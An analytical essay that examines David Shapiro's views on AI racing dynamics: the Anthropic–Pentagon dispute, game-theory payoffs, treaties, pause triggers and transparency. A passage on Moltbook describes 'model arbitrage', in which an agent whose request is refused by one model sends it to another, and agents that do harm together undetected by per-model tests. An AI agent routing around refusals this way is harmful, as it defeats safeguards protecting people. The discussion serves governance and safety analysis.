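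But he also wrote that the Pentagon accepted the same two restrictions from OpenAI that night. If it did, OpenAI won the contract with the safeguards in place, and the government punished Anthropic for saying no in public. That would show the risk of publicly refusing this administration, but would give little support to the idea that competition drives out safety.

Others doubt that the restrictions were the same. Zvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, says OpenAI seems to have accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. He thinks OpenAI regards anything that crosses its red lines as already illegal, which would make "any lawful use" acceptable to it. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that officials quickly contradicted the account given by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that more than 300 Google employees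 and 60 OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging their companies to take the same position as Anthropic. If Zvi is right, competition weakened a safeguard, because OpenAI's willingness to sign let the Pentagon turn down stricter terms. Shapiro would then be wrong about the contract, but his broader argument would be stronger.

The loss of the contract and the blacklisting are also different kinds of punishment. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that suppliers often restrict how customers use a technology, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Competition explains why the Pentagon could go elsewhere, but not why Hegseth went on to blacklist the company, since a government could blacklist even a supplier with no rivals.

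### What happened to Anthropic afterwards?

One of Shapiro's predictions failed within days. He wrote that the AI models supporting American operations against Iran would not include Anthropic's. On 7 March a New York Times explainer, *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), cited two people familiar with Anthropic's technology who said US forces were using it in that war. Anthropic had a head start in classified work through its partnership with the software company Palantir, and the explainer reported that rival models were not yet in use on classified systems. Anthropic's models were therefore harder to replace, at least at first, than Shapiro had assumed.

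Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to a timeline by Failure First (2026), Palantir was exploring other AI partners by 12 March, and several technology firms filed briefs supporting Anthropic on 16 March. Two days later, the administration told the court that the red lines were an "unacceptable risk to national security". It thus officially claimed that the limits themselves were the problem, whereas Shapiro had blamed the public refusal. The court scheduled a hearing for 24 March on whether to suspend the blacklisting while the case continued.

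Shapiro expected Anthropic to get "a press cycle of admiration and a shrinking market share". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues nearly the opposite. Anthropic sells itself as the trustworthy AI company, so publicly opposing the Pentagon may attract enough customers to make up for the lost contracts, while OpenAI's deal could hurt its own brand. Caution can therefore help a company compete when customers value trustworthiness.

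The government later acted against Anthropic's products as well. Shapiro says in *Anthropic thinks FOOM is near* that it used export controls to shut down the company's Fable and Mythos models. This suggests that fear of China doesn't always stop Washington from restraining an American developer, although export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so the step may have been part of the rivalry. Anthropic announced new versions of both models in November, and by December it was one of the six companies working with the White House on audits. It had not become irrelevant, but these events don't show how much influence it kept over military AI.

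### Has competition lowered safety?

The Pentagon's contracts and Nvidia's lobbying are good evidence that companies compete. Showing that competition lowered safety would require finding a safeguard that a developer dropped but would have kept if it had no rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts the balance towards speed. Beyond a certain number, the firms race even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. If real companies behave like this, the share of staff and computing power they give to safety should fall as the number of rivals grows. The Anthropic dispute cannot test that prediction, because it concerned what a customer could do with a finished model.

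METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* comes closer. Using internal data that Anthropic shared, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

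A company protecting its lead would do that, and so would one trying not to speed up the race. Either way, competition left outsiders with less evidence to judge a development that matters to safety. Outside checks were useful here, since METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

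The redactions may affect how Anthropic's rivals behave, though they don't show that Anthropic skipped a test or released a more dangerous model. Competitors now know that Anthropic has sped up, but they can't see much of the evidence for how it did so or how long the speedup might last. If they think they are falling behind, they may take more risks, as people did in the race experiment.

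## What remedies did Shapiro propose, and would they work?

Shapiro's first remedy was to give every AI system the same three goals, which he called "heuristic imperatives": reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, an admirer's forum post, gives a version that a developer could paste into a chatbot's instructions. It also raises the problem that a rich and all-knowing AI in a world without people would satisfy all three goals, since nobody would be left to suffer.

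Shapiro has a partial answer. In a post of 11 August 2024, according to Personal Learnings, he argued that a curious machine would find a universe with humans more interesting than one without. Combined with the goal of reducing suffering, curiosity would give the machine a reason to keep people alive and comfortable, though not necessarily in charge.

The GATO framework of 2023 was the plan for spreading these goals. GATO Framework's *AI Coordination Strategy* divides the work into seven layers, each broader than the last:

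1. **Model alignment.** Developers train individual models to follow human values.
2. **Autonomous systems.** Engineers make the software built around the models secure and robust.
3. **Decentralized network.** Groups of AI systems oversee one another, using consensus algorithms and shared ledgers such as blockchains.
4. **Corporate adoption.** Companies set up ethics committees and internal policies.
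5. **National regulation.** Governments pass laws on developing and using AI.
6. **International treaty.** States agree on common safety standards.
7. **Global consensus.** People everywhere come to agree on the values AI should serve.

*The GATO Framework* rejects moratoriums. It relies on independent local groups, called "GATO Cells", to spread its principles until rivals converge on them.

Shared goals could in theory end a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners partly because they don't want a rival to win, and that motive weakens if the rival's AI would pursue the same goals. The invented example of two developers gives the same result. With the catastrophe loss L at 40, a developer that valued its rival's gains as much as its own would try to maximize their combined payoff. That payoff is 12 if both are careful, 6 if one races and 2 if both race, so the developer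 would be careful whatever its rival did.

But GATO put the shared goals into the machines, although the race is between companies and governments. Two companies could give their chatbots identical instructions and still each want to be the first to sell. GATO's top four layers do deal with people and institutions, but the national layer is also supposed to promote "competitiveness".

Critics at the time objected that treaties take too long. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. GATO's cells could begin on the lower layers without a treaty, but their work would not bind a company that ignored it. The Outer Space Treaty, which Shapiro later took as his model, was quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in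 June 1966, and states began signing it the following January.

### Speed, with conditions for stopping

By August 2024 Shapiro wanted AI development to speed up. Personal Learnings reports that in "The Case for Accelerationism" he set the aim of maximising "AI research man-hours per day". He argued that neither China nor America would really pause. He also made a moral argument that delay harms people too, because AI could relieve a great deal of suffering and help the world avoid climate tipping points.

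Shapiro's moral argument against delay depends on the numbers. Suppose advanced AI would prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Shapiro's headline estimate of that risk, published two days later, was 12.7%, so he would need to show that a year of extra safety work would remove less than about a seventeenth of it. Climate tipping points strengthen his case, because a delay could make some climate damage permanent, but he would also have to show that AI would arrive in time to prevent it.

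His point about China is a stronger argument against a pause by America alone than against an international one. The campaign group PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign, according to the answer Astral Codex Ten quotes from its website. It also wants oversight during training runs, and would let companies release a model only after tests found no dangerous capabilities.

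*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* gives a different reason to continue. It argues that alignment researchers who worked mostly from theory achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas about how AI would behave. If so, researchers need capable models to study. That is a good reason to let them keep using existing models, but a pause on training larger ones could still allow that.

Less than three weeks later, Shapiro accepted that a pause could sometimes be right. "If, When, and How to Pause AI", dated 6 September 2024, argued that the pause movement lacked historical, economic and geopolitical grounding. But according to Personal Learnings, it named three triggers that would justify stopping: a spike in unemployment caused by AI, the use of AI to design bioweapons, and social destabilisation. He proposed treaties with "red lines" that no country may cross and bodies to monitor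 compliance, which he preferred to bombing data centres.

The triggers differ in how much warning they give. Unemployment shows up in official statistics after people have lost their jobs, but a government can still support them and slow further automation. A pathogen might be discovered only when people fell ill, so a useful trigger would have to be a test result showing that a model could help design one.

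*AI breakout time* suggests leaving a margin by setting the limit on AI development far enough below the dangerous level for inspectors to catch a violator before it reached that level. The precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which restricted enrichment so that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post by the Existential Risk Observatory, describes a treaty under which countries would pause when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Those risks can include the loss of control over an AI system, which a trigger based on lost jobs would not cover.

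The Outer Space Treaty is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because Cold War rivals signed it while racing each other to the Moon. It bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but neither side needed them there because ground-based missiles could already reach any target. The Soviet Union also tested a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before circling the Earth once, and the United States decided that the tests did not break the treaty. AI developers could exploit a vague red line in the same way, by stopping just short of what its wording forbids.

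States most readily accept limits they would want anyway. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) argues for a rule that a human must authorise any lethal force, because an army whose machines escalate on their own endangers itself first. A commander has reason to follow that rule even if the enemy breaks it. A limit on training powerful models would be much harder to agree on, because a country that ignored it might gain a lead.

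### What would a penalty have to do?

The worked payoffs show what a treaty could add. With L at 40, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Now suppose a monitoring body reliably fines any racer 4:

| L = 40 | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6 | −2 |
| Race, no penalty | 8 | 1 |
| Race, penalty of 4 | 4 | −3 |

Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Any reliable penalty above 3 would have this effect. If inspectors caught only half the racers, the penalty would have to exceed 6, so a treaty with weak inspections needs harsher penalties.

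A penalty also deters developers that don't believe in the danger. A developer that expects no catastrophe gains 4 by racing against a careful rival and 5 by racing against another racer, so a reliable penalty above 5 deters it. The same penalty works in the pathogen example, where one company's care is useless once its rival races.

The penalty would be hard to impose on countries. A government can fine its own companies, but no court can make the United States or China pay. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects instead, and they think such sabotage would be fairly easy. The threat might deter governments even without a world court, but a mistaken attack could start a war.

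### Racing in the open

Shapiro moved further towards speed on 10 February 2025, in "Game Theory Optimal Strategy for AI Safety and Dominance: Acceleration and Transparency". Personal Learnings lists its five axioms:

1. Nobody can slow AI down.
2. American dominance is preferable.
3. Releasing AI early makes it safer.
4. Companies pursue profit.
5. The first mover has an advantage.

From these he concluded that the best strategy for America and its companies was to combine aggressive development with "radical transparency". He thought Anthropic was wrongly doing the opposite, because it held back its own work while asking for export controls. The company was still asking for them in May 2026. Jones (2026), of Failure-First AI Research, lists three requests in an Anthropic policy document: tighter controls on computing power, support for exporting American AI, and action against "distillation",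 in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers.

Shapiro's first axiom could mean that no single company or country can stop everyone else, which is plausible and fits the prisoner's dilemma. It could also mean that the main competitors couldn't slow down even if they agreed to, which supporters of a treaty dispute. His conclusion depends on the second, stronger claim. If only the first is true, a treaty with inspections remains possible, and he would have to compare it with acceleration before calling acceleration optimal. His own September 2024 post had described how such a treaty might work.

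Events in 2026 support the weaker reading. The US government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which showed that a government can stop a leading product, but other developers carried on. Shapira, a podcaster who wants AI paused, welcomed the controls as a precedent, though he thought the government had acted clumsily and from bad motives.

Lawfare argues that such bans send foreign users to open Chinese models. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, already build on Qwen, a Chinese family of models. Because the ban covered foreign nationals, it also shut out many of the American laboratories' own engineers. Foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories. This gives Shapiro's criticism of Anthropic some support, since a country that wants its AI to dominate can lose users by withholding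 it. But the ban was on models, whereas Anthropic was asking for controls on chips, which China can't replace as easily as Singapore can replace a model.

### Does transparency slow a race?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that can see exactly what its rival is doing still does better by racing. Transparency can help only if the developers meet repeatedly. A developer that breaks an agreement then gains 2 in each round until its rival notices, and loses 5 in each round after the rival starts racing too. Transparency helps the rival notice sooner, which reduces the total gain from cheating.

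Transparency can do more in the assurance game. With L at 90, two developers that publish convincing evidence of their precautions can settle on 6 each instead of −4. But evidence of racing gives the rival a reason to race too. Shapiro tells companies to develop aggressively and show everyone that they are doing it, which in this game would confirm each developer's fear that the other is racing.

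*Racing to the Precipice* seems to count against Shapiro as well, because the race it models is safest when no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Citing that paper, EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* lists transparency among the things that make a race more dangerous. But a real company knows a good deal about its own skill. Shapiro wants it to tell others, and in the model that sometimes helps. With two moderately hostile teams (e = 0.5) and μ at 1, if each team already knows its own skill, making that information public lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

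The advantage reverses when skill matters much more than risk-taking. When μ is increased to 4, the paper's formulas give about 5% when skill is private and 12% when it is public. A strong team that can't see its rivals will usually feel safe enough to take every precaution.

Sharing safety tests and accident records could reassure a rival without helping it catch up, but publishing methods would narrow the gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams disclose their skill but not their safety levels, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.4 and 80% with a lead of 0.1. Publishing methods is also hard to reconcile with Shapiro's second and fifth axioms, unless America can keep its advantage through chips, talent and customers.

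Personal Learnings tags the February post "open source" as well as game theory, so Shapiro's idea of transparency may include publishing models. Publishing them would make the bioweapon problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI systems with a virologist's skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A company also can't recall a model once others have copied it.

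### Making cooperation pay

Shapiro proposed "generative mutualism" in a January 2026 post, where he also argued that a rich elite couldn't safely get rid of everyone else. According to Personal Learnings, he meant cooperation that moves a whole system to a state in which everyone can gain more than before. One of his examples is endosymbiosis, in which one cell came to live inside another, forming a combined cell whose descendants include all animals and plants.

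In the worked example, generative mutualism would replace the developers' payoffs. For instance, two companies that owned shares in each other would both lose if either one's haste destroyed value. But somebody has to set this up while the old payoffs still apply. The two kinds of cell came to depend on each other so completely that neither could leave, whereas American and Chinese developers can leave any partnership, and each has a reason to if it expects to win.

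Mutualism also requires each side to have something to offer. In *What do the elites actually do for us?*, Shapiro says that once machines create value without human input, most people become a "useless class" and the elites "also kinda become useless". If so, neither group would need the other's work. The remaining argument, that the two groups share a planet and can't safely fight, supports a truce but not yet a partnership.

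His other 2026 proposal was more practical and responded to Moltbook, which Fortune (2026) describes as Reddit for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Shapiro called both platforms an "absolute security nightmare" in his video, according to Video Highlight's summary, *Moltbook*.

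Personal Learnings reports that Shapiro's example of a failure between agents, in the accompanying newsletter, was "model arbitrage", in which an agent whose request is refused by one model sends it to another. Tech Policy Press' *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* makes a similar point: agents can do harm together even when no individual model appears to break a rule, so testing the models one at a time won't catch it.

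Shapiro proposes a network that checks every request, even from familiar agents, and gives each agent only the permissions its job requires. Agents would also earn reputations, and the incentives would make good behaviour a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent would gain by cheating while the others behaved well. Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 10 to it in future business, it can gain 3 by cheating, and the network catches half of all cheats. The agent would lose 5 on average by cheating, more than it would gain, so it behaves. But if its owner can open a new account for 1, the reputation is worth no more than 1, and cheating becomes profitable. To prevent this, the network would have to make new identities expensive or tie them to real people.

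*Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* argues instead for making a human legally responsible for whatever an AI does, which would let courts use existing law. This is also a penalty, but a court can impose it on someone whose agent never joined Shapiro's network. Neither remedy would reach an anonymous attacker running a copied model at home.

Shapiro's network design also has less to do with the original race than GATO did. The three layers of his 2026 version roughly match the first three of GATO's seven. It omits the layers for companies, governments and treaties, although companies and governments were the competitors he had blamed in July 2024.

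### Can he urge speed and warn against a race?

Shapiro adopted accelerationism about six weeks after warning that competition was pushing developers past safety. He later listed the belief that fast AI is dangerous AI among the doomers' three flawed premises, in April 2025, according to Personal Learnings. The positions are compatible if the danger comes from skipping precautions, not from speed itself. A company could hire twice as many researchers, finish sooner and test just as thoroughly. His target of more AI research hours could also include safety research.

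Whether companies would do that depends on how much performance they must give up for safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) lists the severity of that trade-off among the factors that may determine how much risk competitors take. Customers may reward a company for protecting them, but precautions that protect only other people use staff and computers that could otherwise speed up development.

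Shapiro's best answer is that early release gives society time to correct AI while it is still weak. According to Personal Learnings, he argued in a post of 5 September 2024 that superintelligence would develop gradually under pressure from consumers, businesses, regulators, armed forces and scientists. Armies, for example, would demand reliable systems with kill switches. He pairs speed with openness because secret development would remove most of this pressure. Moltbook is a fair example of how early release can help, since its makers released it in a hurry and people quickly found its flaws. *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* welcomes the chance to work on such problems before AI becomes superintelligent.

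This answer works for failures that people can survive and learn from, but a terminal race is dangerous because it may end in one that they can't. Shapiro allowed for that in September 2024, when he made bioweapon design a reason to pause. Someone could consistently hold that AI should advance quickly until tests show it can design bioweapons, and then stop. But stopping requires inspectors, penalties and an agreement with China, all of which take time to set up. If Shapiro still wants that option, he has to drop the axiom that nobody can slow AI down, and governments have to start setting up these measures while companies are still speeding up development.
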